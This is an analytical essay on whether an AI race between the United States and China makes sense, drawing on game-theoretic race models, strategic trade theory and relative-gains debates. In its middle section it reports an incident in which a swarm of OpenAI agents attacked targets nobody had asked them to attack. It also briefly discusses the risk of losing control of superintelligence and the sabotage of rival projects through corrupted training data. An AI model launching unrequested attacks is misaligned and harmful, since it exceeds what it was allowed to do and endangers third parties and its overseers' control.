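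Much depends on whether the gap between the leader and its rivals closes. Arbel and Tokson expect it to in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They argue that technologies usually have diminishing returns, and that chips, industrial capacity and electricity would eventually hold the leader back. Anthropic argues the opposite in *2028* (2026) because, it says, companies with more compute can run more experiments and discover better algorithms, which make their compute more productive. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI does more of the research.

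Recent evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research better than the claim that this gives one developer a head start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He added that this was starting to happen across the industry. A developer gets a head start only if its rivals automate their research later.

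The leader must then turn its better AI into military dominance. Aschenbrenner compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. In the lesser degree, new drones or a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure might let a state subdue its rivals without affecting their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would require the leader to overcome those weapons too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a working missile shield.

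This condition is hard to meet. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, because many of the deterrent's systems are not networked. Mateusz adds that a country can be much more powerful than a rival and still be unable to impose its will without unacceptable losses, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

In the last step, the leader keeps control. With a strategic monopoly, it could stop anyone else from building a comparable system, and Hendrycks and colleagues think its advantage might last for years or indefinitely. They also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow. If this is right, an early lead of a few months could determine who holds power for generations.

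Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because a rival that believed the argument would act before the project succeeded. It could spy on the project, corrupt its training data, hack the cooling systems of its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what counts as escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

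They also note that a race could make leaders accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

Anthropic's argument for American leadership in AI assumes an advantage much smaller than a strategic monopoly. *2028* describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. That lead gives democracies time to set rules for AI and leverage in negotiations with China. In the other, Chinese models are only months behind, and their low price wins customers in much of the world. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, but it states plainly that the competition has no point at which one side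 has conclusively won.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Anthropic also claims that a large lead would make AI safer, because developers who are nearly level feel more pressure to skip precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the same result. In it, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between teams. Their model leaves out what each side does to change the lead. Export controls widen it, but they may also increase enmity by convincing the other side that it will be shut out of the benefits. If a policy doubled both Δ and e, the leader's safety level would stay the same.

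Amodei has since put more weight on using the time a lead provides. In September 2026 he proposed that companies slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He cited the acceleration in AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead.

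Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that careful developers can build it safely. He also concedes that being ahead gives a company influence over its competitors' safety practices but speeds up the whole field. Arbel and Tokson describe one way this happens. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

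### Rational states and a self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman grant the two main assumptions of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They conclude from these assumptions that racing would be a mistake, for three reasons.

The most immediate danger is war. A state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to attack the rival's data centres first. The authors see three ways to avoid this, none of them comforting:

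- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it.
- The leader might hide its progress, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres and spies are looking for it.
- The rival might hold back because it still expects to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they could not control it. It would probably give them a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, because gradual improvement would let rivals keep up or intervene. But sudden improvement would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

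The remaining danger is domestic, because the people who control a system that could overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower their own country's institutions. Americans who want to win the race in order to protect democracy might lose democracy to whoever runs the American project.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their text implies that the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should therefore do what it expects its rival to do, because holding back is better if the rival holds back (10 rather than 2) and racing is better if the rival races (1 rather than 0).

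With these payoffs, a state needs only a little trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

The result is sensitive to the value of racing alone, however. If that were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it fully trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think the value is low. Someone who expects a quick, safe and bloodless victory will assign it a higher value, so the disagreement is mostly about this payoff.

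The paper also shows how a rational state might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, which is again an enmity of 1, building is the smaller risk. If they instead think Chinese dominance would be only a quarter as bad as extinction, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the danger from not building is equivalent to a 6.5% chance of extinction, so holding back is safer.

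Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the size of the prize vary. Two states each choose to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe has a cost C, which can be greater than the value of winning. Depending on these values and on how far ahead the leader is, the model has four kinds of outcome:

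- Both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both pause, because the cost of a catastrophe outweighs anything they could win.
- Each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to, as in Katzke and Futerman's game.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

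Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters by scientists and public opinion polls. But the model depends on what the decision-makers believe. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's proposal by refusing a slowdown and repeating that whoever wins AI wins.

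Supporters of racing have replied that no agreement to hold back would last. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for this reason, although they don't favour an all-out race either. They argue that armies want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Katzke and Futerman answer that verification can be far from perfect, since a state needs only enough confidence to pass the threshold. They also think satellites could spot the data centres that a superintelligence project would need, but admit this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

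### What would the winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen, an independent American writer, asks what a country would do with its lead if it won the race safely. If the United States built AGI a year or two before China, China would know that it could be done and would have a strong reason to hurry. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek international approval to bomb them, share the technology with China to win its cooperation, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the aggressive options, and the peaceful ones give up the lead. Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't help if its best plan were one that the government had already refused to carry out.

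Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that the only way to win for good is to disable the other side permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. The lead is temporary unless politicians intend to do that, and if they do, voters ought to hear about it.

Advocates of American leadership have two replies. One is that a temporary lead is still valuable. Amodei's 2024 essay proposed that a coalition of democracies use the threat of its military superiority and the offer of a share in AI's benefits to win over more and more countries. In *2028*, Anthropic likewise hopes that a lead will attract allies, customers and talent, which would then extend it. This answers Gwern's question, but it implies that being first brings a much smaller benefit. A lead that improves a country's bargaining position is worth having, as Arbel and Tokson agree,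 but it would hardly justify a 10% risk of extinction.

The other reply is that a fast enough intelligence recursion would give the winner options that no one can foresee. That could be true, but people would have to accept the risk of a race without knowing what they would gain. Mateusz considers the case where a country races on this basis and is wrong about the decisive advantage. Both sides could end up with powerful military AI and no advantage over each other, in a standoff like the Cold War.

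In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts questions whether moving fast benefits even the country that does it. She separates what people are doing from what is in their interest, since people can act as if they are in a race when their incentives don't make it one. She compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a huge wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city can't conclude that pulling in its horse is a good idea just because other cities are pulling in theirs.

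Amodei would probably reply that builders can influence AI's risks, which he has argued depend on how carefully developers train and test their models. If so, it matters who builds advanced AI first. But careful work takes time, so this is an argument for having a cautious builder in the lead, not for everyone to go faster. Grace's point also removes a common excuse for not negotiating, because if racing isn't in a rival's interest, the rival may be mistaken and open to persuasion.

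Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that there will be an overall winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts an "asymmetric" division in which American companies lead in the most advanced models and services, while Chinese companies could lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and putting AI into factories and machines. Being ahead in one area does not automatically help in another. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which Kahl wrote earlier with Mitre, divides the contest into several races, including ones to adopt AI in the military and across the economy. It warns that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider competition.

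Anthropic accepts part of this. It lists domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts, and acknowledges that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. But it calls model intelligence the most important front because it drives the others. Kahl's forecast is convincing as long as AI improves at a pace that armies and factories can absorb. It would fail if an intelligence recursion gave one developer a system that could solve the problems of manufacturing and adoption by itself, so both sides' positions depend on whether that will happen.

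### Firms and agencies in place of states

Most of these writers treat the United States and China as the players. Roussel and colleagues include only two because computing power and talent are so concentrated. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models individual cabinets of AI chips but still gives each nation a single strategy. Replacing each state with several firms and agencies that have different payoffs changes the conclusions.

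The competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model are development teams, which can be firms in the same country. Suppose two American firms have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, the best Chinese firm has 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the United States acts as one team, it leads by 0.4 and can choose a safety level of 0.4. If the American firms compete, the leader is ahead by only 0.05 and can choose a safety level of only 0.05. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 95%, although the American lead over China hasn't changed. A national lead therefore allows more safety only if the firms in the leading country do not race one another. Amodei's plan for coordination between companies addresses this problem, but he notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

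A country and its companies may also differ in their enmity toward rivals. The US government might care little whether OpenAI or Anthropic builds an AI system first, because either would pay American taxes and be available to the American military, while their shareholders care a great deal. But a company with customers and investors in many countries may worry less than the Pentagon does about a Chinese success.

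A state also has no single value of enmity, e, if its agencies disagree about the effects of a rival's victory. A defence ministry might think it would be a catastrophe while a trade ministry expects it to bring cheap imports. The state may then act as if e were 1 when it issues export licences and 0.1 when it negotiates over trade.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, each deciding how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI automates programming for AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Each lab considers only the danger to itself when choosing its speed.

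In the main version of the model, the racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions, not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The model adds the size of the difference and an account of its cause. At racing speed, a month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. The labs' impatience for the prize and their neglect of the danger to others would together explain passing up a reduction of only 0.75 points, so the rest must come from the wish to beat the other labs.

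All of this can happen without a foreign enemy. Removing commercial competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%. It closes less of the gap if the labs have already begun to take into account the danger they pose to one another. One lab slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that binds all the labs.

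Gan also finds that the race would end if every lab published its findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and all three would slow to the coordinated pace. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors. Still, the finding contradicts the usual view that leaks and copying threaten the leader's safety margin, because the secrecy that protects a lead also makes labs more willing to race for one.

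In Katzke and Futerman's game, two governments might both prefer to hold back while their companies prefer to race. Suppose a company would get a payoff of 12 from racing while the other held back, because it would keep the profits and suffer little of the harm from a war. The governments would then be in a trust dilemma, while the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between the governments would work only if each could stop its own companies from racing, so verification would have to check for that ability as well as for good faith.

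Roussel and colleagues' four outcomes depend on W in the same way. An American company that comes second to another American company may lose most of its market, so its W is close to 1. The United States still keeps most of the benefit, so W for the country is close to 0. The firms could therefore be in the part of the model where everyone races, even though their government would be content with a pause.

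Sabotage also becomes a less reliable deterrent. The threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is meant to discourage governments from bidding for dominance, but a company might begin an intelligence recursion for commercial reasons, without asking anyone. A foreign intelligence agency would see the same data centres and rapid progress either way, and might attack a country whose leaders had never decided to race. To benefit from the standoff, a government has to know what its companies are doing and be able to stop them.

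Whether better AI leads to military dominance also depends on how quickly government agencies adopt it. Kahl and Mitre report that American national security agencies lack early access to the latest models, buy technology slowly and have a culture that resists change. A company's six-month lead does not help the armed forces if they need two years to adopt its model.

Companies don't always want to go faster than their governments do. After Amodei called for a slower pace, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto, but Trump refused. Supporting a slowdown that would bind every competitor puts a company at little disadvantage, especially if it is already ahead. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports that Elon Musk of xAI thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Even so, a model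 in which "the United States" has one preferred speed could not represent the disagreement between these companies and Trump.

Gwern asks people who say "we" should win the race who this "you" is, and why they are sure it will carry out their plan. The same question applies to Grace's wooden horse. A chief executive may gain money and fame by pulling it through the gates even if the city would be better off leaving it outside. If it contains treasure, the people who open it will decide who gets a share. Katzke and Futerman expect those people to be one company, the leader of a project or part of the national security establishment, and to have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Amodei himself ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

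## Economic and political theories of who gains

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the chance of disaster depends heavily on what a country would get if its rival won. Game theorists usually assume what that payoff is, while economists have studied whether one country's progress makes another richer or poorer. Political scientists add that a government might refuse a deal that would make its country richer because a rival would gain more from it.

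### Do countries compete as companies do?

In the early 1990s many Western politicians blamed their countries' economic troubles on a failure to compete abroad, and President Clinton compared each nation to a big corporation in a global market. The economist Paul Krugman rejected the comparison in *Competitiveness* (1994). A company that can't pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders goes out of business, but a country doesn't. A trade surplus also doesn't show that a country is winning. Mexico ran huge surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it and it still had to pay interest on its debts.

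Countries also buy far more from their rivals than companies do. Pepsi's workers buy almost nothing from Coca-Cola, so Pepsi's success tends to come at Coke's expense, but the big industrial economies are one another's main customers and suppliers. When Japanese firms become more productive, the main effect is higher Japanese wages, and Americans may also get better goods, lower prices and a larger market to sell in.

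Krugman accepted that a country could in principle lose from foreign competition. If it had to keep cutting its export prices, its people could produce more every year and still afford less. To test this for the United States, he compared official measures of output per hour of work and of what that output could buy at import prices. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and its purchasing power by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated, the rates were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower productivity growth at home therefore explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power, and foreign competition could explain very little.

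The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2011), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued that people who deny they are in a race stay complacent until ten million manufacturing jobs are gone. It also ranked the United States last among 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over a decade. The ranking is weak evidence that the United States was losing out, because one of the 40 would rank last even if all of them were getting richer.

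The lost jobs are a better objection. Krugman had mocked the economist Lester Thurow's estimate that trade deficits had pushed a million Americans out of manufacturing and into jobs that paid 30% less. Since more than 100 million Americans had jobs, this would have lowered the average wage by less than 0.3%, when the actual fall was 6%. If foreign competition had destroyed all of the ten million lost jobs that ITIF cites, the same arithmetic would lower the average wage by up to 3%. That is much harder to dismiss, but ITIF would have to show that competition caused the losses.

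Krugman's figures are for a country that exported only about a tenth of its output. A small country that bought most of its AI from abroad would depend more on the terms of those purchases. Krugman also conceded that countries are rivals for status and power, which his figures did not measure.

### Whose company is it?

In his 1990 article *Who Is Us?*, Robert Reich, later Clinton's labour secretary, asked whether Americans should care more about companies that Americans own or companies that employ Americans. He imagined an American-owned corporation that does most of its hiring, research and complex manufacturing overseas, and a foreign-owned one that does much of that work in the United States. He thought the foreign-owned company mattered more to the country's future.

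Laura Tyson, who later chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, answered in The American Prospect that hardly any companies looked like either of these. In 1988 American multinationals still had 78% of their assets and 74% of their employees at home, and American companies did less than 9% of their research abroad. A 1991 rejoinder in the same magazine cited profits instead, noting that foreign affiliates earned 43% of American corporations' total profits in the first half of 1990.

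Both sets of figures can be right, because a company's wages, profits and products don't all go to the same place. An American AI company could employ researchers in California, rent a data centre in Norway, pay dividends to a Canadian pension fund and save time for an accountant in Kenya. How much each country gains from the company depends on how large these benefits are.

Governments can secure some of the benefits for their own countries without owning a national champion. Tyson describes how the European Community decided that a chip's origin depended on where a key manufacturing step took place, regardless of who owned the company. Japanese and American firms responded by planning new or larger chip factories in Europe. A government that only taxes and regulates, as the administrative-unit view describes, could use similar rules to attract data centres.

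Tyson thought ownership mattered most where there were few suppliers. Six Japanese companies dominated the world market for memory chips and also made computers. She cited evidence that during a shortage in 1987 and 1988 they used their control over chip supplies against American and European computer makers. An AI developer that sells both access to its model and products built on it could do the same to customers whose products compete with its own.

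### When a rival's success costs money

The main economic argument for governments to race also depends on markets having only a few sellers. Two or three firms that share a market can earn large profits, whereas competition among many firms leaves each with little more than it needs to stay in business. A government may be able to shift some of those large profits to its own firm. James Brander and Barbara Spencer worked out this argument in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985), a founding paper of strategic trade theory.

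Suppose two firms, one in Home and one in Foreign, make the same product and sell it only in other countries. Each firm chooses how much to make, given what it expects the other to make. The price per unit is $12 above the cost of production, minus $1 for every million units the two firms sell in total. Without subsidies, each firm sells 4 million units at $4 above cost and makes a profit of $16 million.

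Home's government now pays its firm $3 for every unit. The Home firm expands to 6 million units, and the Foreign firm, expecting this, cuts back to 3 million. The price falls to $3 above cost. The Home firm earns $36 million, including $18 million from Home's taxpayers.

| | Home's net gain | Foreign's net gain | Price above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | $16 million | $16 million | $4.00 |
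| Home subsidises | $18 million | $9 million | $3.00 |
| Both subsidise | $11.5 million | $11.5 million | $2.40 |

The last row shows the outcome if Foreign's government retaliates and each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's. Both countries end up worse off than if neither had subsidized, and buyers elsewhere pay less for the product. Two governments could therefore be in a subsidy race over AI while most of the gains go to people in other countries.

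The advantage is also easily lost. Home's $3 subsidy raises its net gain by only $2 million. If foreigners own more than a tenth of the Home firm, so much of the subsidised profit leaves the country that Home would do better without the subsidy. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the government's best policy is usually to tax its exporter. Before subsidising AI companies in this way, a government would need to know how they compete and who owns them, and both could change within a year.

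Governments can also misjudge which industries are worth having. Reich and Ira Magaziner urged the United States to move into industries with high value added per worker. Krugman found that cigarettes and petroleum refining scored very highly on this measure, while aerospace and electronics were roughly average. Industries with a lot of expensive equipment have high value added per worker because the equipment has to be paid for. An AI company with a small staff and an enormous bill for chips may score highly for the same reason.

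Paul Samuelson argued in 2004 that a country can lose when its trading partner becomes more productive, even without subsidies or unusual profits. The country gets cheaper imports if the partner gets better at making what it already exports, but can lose if the partner gets better at making what the country itself exports.

Suppose two countries, Home and Foreign, have 100 workers each, and everyone spends half their income on software and half on shirts. In a day, a Home worker can make two programs or one shirt, and a Foreign worker can make half a program or three shirts. Home specialises in programs and Foreign in shirts, and through trade Home ends up with 100 programs and 150 shirts a day. Without trade, it would have 100 programs and 50 shirts. Now suppose Foreign workers become better at writing programs.

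| Programs a Foreign worker can make in a day | What Home consumes in a day |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 programs, 150 shirts |
| 3 | 100 programs, 100 shirts |
| 6 | 100 programs, 50 shirts |
| 12 | 200 programs, 50 shirts |

Home's workers are as productive as before, but each program they make trades for fewer shirts. When Foreign workers can make six programs, they are three times as productive as Home's workers at both jobs, so neither country gains from trade and Home has lost all its earlier gains. When Foreign workers improve further, Home switches to making shirts and buys programs very cheaply. A partner's progress therefore hurts Home only over a middle range of Foreign productivity, and it never leaves Home poorer than it would be without trade.

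Ralph Gomory and William Baumol, in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000), examined industries that are expensive to enter. Once a country has such an industry, other countries find it hard to take away, even if they could eventually run it just as well. They found that a rich country usually benefits when a very poor trading partner develops, but that the two countries' interests begin to conflict when the partner becomes strong enough to take over many of the rich country's industries.

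This makes the United States and China a harder case than the United States and Kenya. Training a leading model from scratch costs too much for most newcomers, although distillation gives them a cheaper way to enter the market. If Chinese developers match American ones, American companies may earn less abroad while American users pay less for AI. Samuelson showed that such a loss is possible, but not that it is large. Krugman had looked for one in data up to 1990 and found almost none.

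### Does it matter if a rival gains more?

The theories so far assume that each country cares only about its own income. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states can't safely do this. No world government protects them, so a state has to worry that a partner who gains more will later use that gain to build military strength. Economists and political scientists call a state's own gain its absolute gain, and its gain compared with a rival's its relative gain.

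Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between the two. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If k is zero, only the state's own gain matters.

Suppose a deal would give the state 10 and its rival 12. Then U is 10 − 2k, so the deal is worth accepting if k is below 5. If the deal instead gives the state 4 and its rival 12, U is 4 − 8k, which is positive only if k is below 0.5. A state with a k of 1 would accept the first deal, which it values at 8, and refuse the second, which it values at −4 even though it would gain 4.

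In general, the state accepts if k is less than V/(W − V). Doubling both sides' gains leaves this limit unchanged. Promising that AI will make the whole world much richer therefore doesn't address a government's concern about its share.

Under the same formula, concern about the gap could also make an AI race more dangerous. Suppose the winner of the race gets 1 and the loser 0.9, because most of the benefit spreads. If k is zero, enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model is 0.1, and the risk of disaster with two teams is about 10%. If k is 1, each team values winning at 1.1 and losing at 0.8. Enmity then rises to 0.27 and the risk to 25%, although the benefits from AI are unchanged.

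Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) found that Grieco's formula doesn't quite match his description of how states behave. Grieco wrote that a state will decline or limit cooperation if it expects its partner to gain more. But if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, which is positive, so the state should accept. Lieshout also pointed out that a state has to compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses. It may dislike an ally's larger gain but still join the alliance to avoid being destroyed by a common enemy. A country offered American AI on poor terms should likewise compare the offer with having Chinese AI or none.

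A more basic objection is that k shouldn't be a fixed trait of a state. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, where earlier writers had assumed different preferences. The important constraint is the cost of using force. Suppose a deal gives a state 10 and its rival 12, while refusing leaves the state with 5. The rival could later use its lead to attack and seize 6 from the state. If war would cost the rival 8, it won't attack, and the state can safely take the deal. If war would cost it only 2, it will attack and leave the state with 4, so the state should refuse. In both cases the state cares only about what it ends up with, but it appears to care about the gap when the rival can use its lead against it.

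A post by a political science teacher, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), follows Powell in treating states' concern with relative gains as something to explain. It argues that when states divide a fixed good, such as territory, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. The same is true of a scarce supply of chips, but not of a published AI model, which one country can use without taking it from another. The post also notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma stops being one if a player can eliminate the other, since there will be no next round in which to retaliate.

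Powell's argument implies that how much the United States and China care about the division of AI's economic gains depends on whether AI could give either one a decisive strategic advantage. As long as nuclear weapons make war between them ruinous, an American president can tolerate China gaining more from a trade. If AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, even a small gap in gains might be dangerous, and both governments would have reason to give up large benefits to avoid falling behind.

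Duncan Snidal showed that worries about relative gains usually weaken when there are many states. Suppose a deal gives one state 4 and its partner 12. If they are the only two states, the first falls behind by 8. If there are nine others that get nothing, the first state gains on all nine, and its 4 exceeds the average gain of 1.2 among the other ten states. States that accepted such deals would overtake a state that refused them.

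Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the argument in a published exchange. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps. Snidal offered a further proof that his result didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, argued that such analyses relied on two inaccurate assumptions. Snidal's result helps less if a state fears one particular rival, because moving ahead of nine harmless countries doesn't reassure a government that expects the tenth to attack.

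In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that there are two AI contests with different rules. He thinks the United States and China are in a race where the first to finish wins, while other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. Snidal's reasoning fits those other countries well, but it offers much less reassurance to American and Chinese leaders if they see each other as the only rival that counts.

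### Why AI's gains might spread

Some people expect AI to enrich many countries because an economy needs more than clever models. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, made this case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did the growth of cities and changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He expects AI to transform the economy in the same way, as one of many changes that depend on one another.

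Growth will be diffuse if no single laboratory can supply everything it requires. Countries with access to similar models would then differ mainly in what their laws allow, such as how quickly a company can build a power station or whether an AI system may prescribe medicine. National borders would still matter, but more because they separate regulatory jurisdictions than because they separate competing teams.

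Erdil thought AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. It could well happen much earlier, but that would weaken their case for diffuse growth only if AI could also make the other changes by itself, including those that need factories, permits and public consent.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to improve rapidly and transform society, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. A hospital that needs three years to reorganise its work gains little from getting a model three months before a hospital abroad. The gains could still be very uneven, because some countries' firms and public services adapt much faster than others'.

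The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) gives electricity, which took decades to raise productivity measurably, as a precedent for this delay. It also suggests that the leading AI companies' fight for market share is close to a zero-sum game, and that people still see a contest between nations because they project that fight onto the companies' home countries.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group co-founded by the internet scholar Milton Mueller, denies that AI's gains and losses follow national borders. Semiconductors are the third most traded item in the world, and their supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. Data and cloud services are largely borderless. Users choose between American and Chinese models, and developers in both countries advance the technology. The group thinks that, on balance, this competition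 shows signs of benefiting every society.

Countries that trade on this scale depend on one another, but they may not share the gains evenly or depend on each other equally. A country that sells standard components and buys frontier AI may benefit from both trades and still be much easier to replace than the country that supplies its AI.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80000_Hours (2026), in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, that countries without their own frontier models will by default suffer the risks of AI and get few of its benefits. He expects AI to disrupt their economies through systems they don't control. He also expects American companies to use their best models to build better ones, reinvest their revenue in compute and restrict what competitors can see. Open models, which he put about four months behind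 the frontier, would then fall further behind.

Leicht accepts part of the argument about slow change. If a European company learns of a new material a few months after an American one, and both need 24 months to bring a product to market, the delay hardly matters. It would matter much more if AI-run factories could build, test and improve products continuously, or if the American company could patent every discovery first. His disagreement with people who expect diffuse growth is therefore largely about how fast the physical economy will change.

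He also argues that relative gains matter between allies. Better and cheaper goods might make Europeans richer than they are today, even as they become too weak to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases. The version of Powell's argument that looks only at war does not cover this case. An ally that never faces invasion may still have reason to fear dependence, because its supplier can threaten to cut off supplies.

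### What could keep the gains from spreading

Krugman could be relaxed about Japanese productivity partly because workers in both Japan and the United States received most of the benefit of their own country's productivity. AI that replaces workers could break this link between productivity and wages.

Suppose a country without its own AI industry has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to local business owners. Its firms then replace most of their workers with a foreign company's AI, and those workers find no other jobs. Sales rise to 150. Wages fall to 20, local profits rise to 60, and the remaining 70 goes abroad as fees. The owners profit from switching, but the country's income falls from 100 to 80. If the government taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%, its revenue falls from 32 to 20 at a time when many people need help.

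If competition between AI suppliers cut the fees from 70 to 20, the country's income would be 130 instead of 80. The cheap access that optimists expect would therefore greatly benefit a country that owns no AI company. But wages would still be only 20, while profits would rise to 110 and the government would collect 30, slightly less than before anyone used AI. Leicht expects a severe revenue crisis in most countries as income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital, and sees no clean solution. He would rely on corporate income tax, partly because companies that need data centres can't move everything to a tax haven.

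If a small number of people own an AI company's profits, most people in its home country could gain little from its success. Americans who own no shares in AI companies and whose wages fall might gain less from an American victory than a foreign shareholder would. A government could spread the profits through taxes and spending, but people would then gain because of that policy, not because their country came first. Measuring who gains therefore requires tracking owners, workers and users as well as countries.

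Cheap access is also of limited use if someone can withdraw it, as happened to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. A firm that has rebuilt its work around an AI system and let go the people who used to do that work can't easily return to its old methods. The more a country has gained from foreign AI, the more it would lose if it lost access, which gives the supplier's government leverage even without ever using it.

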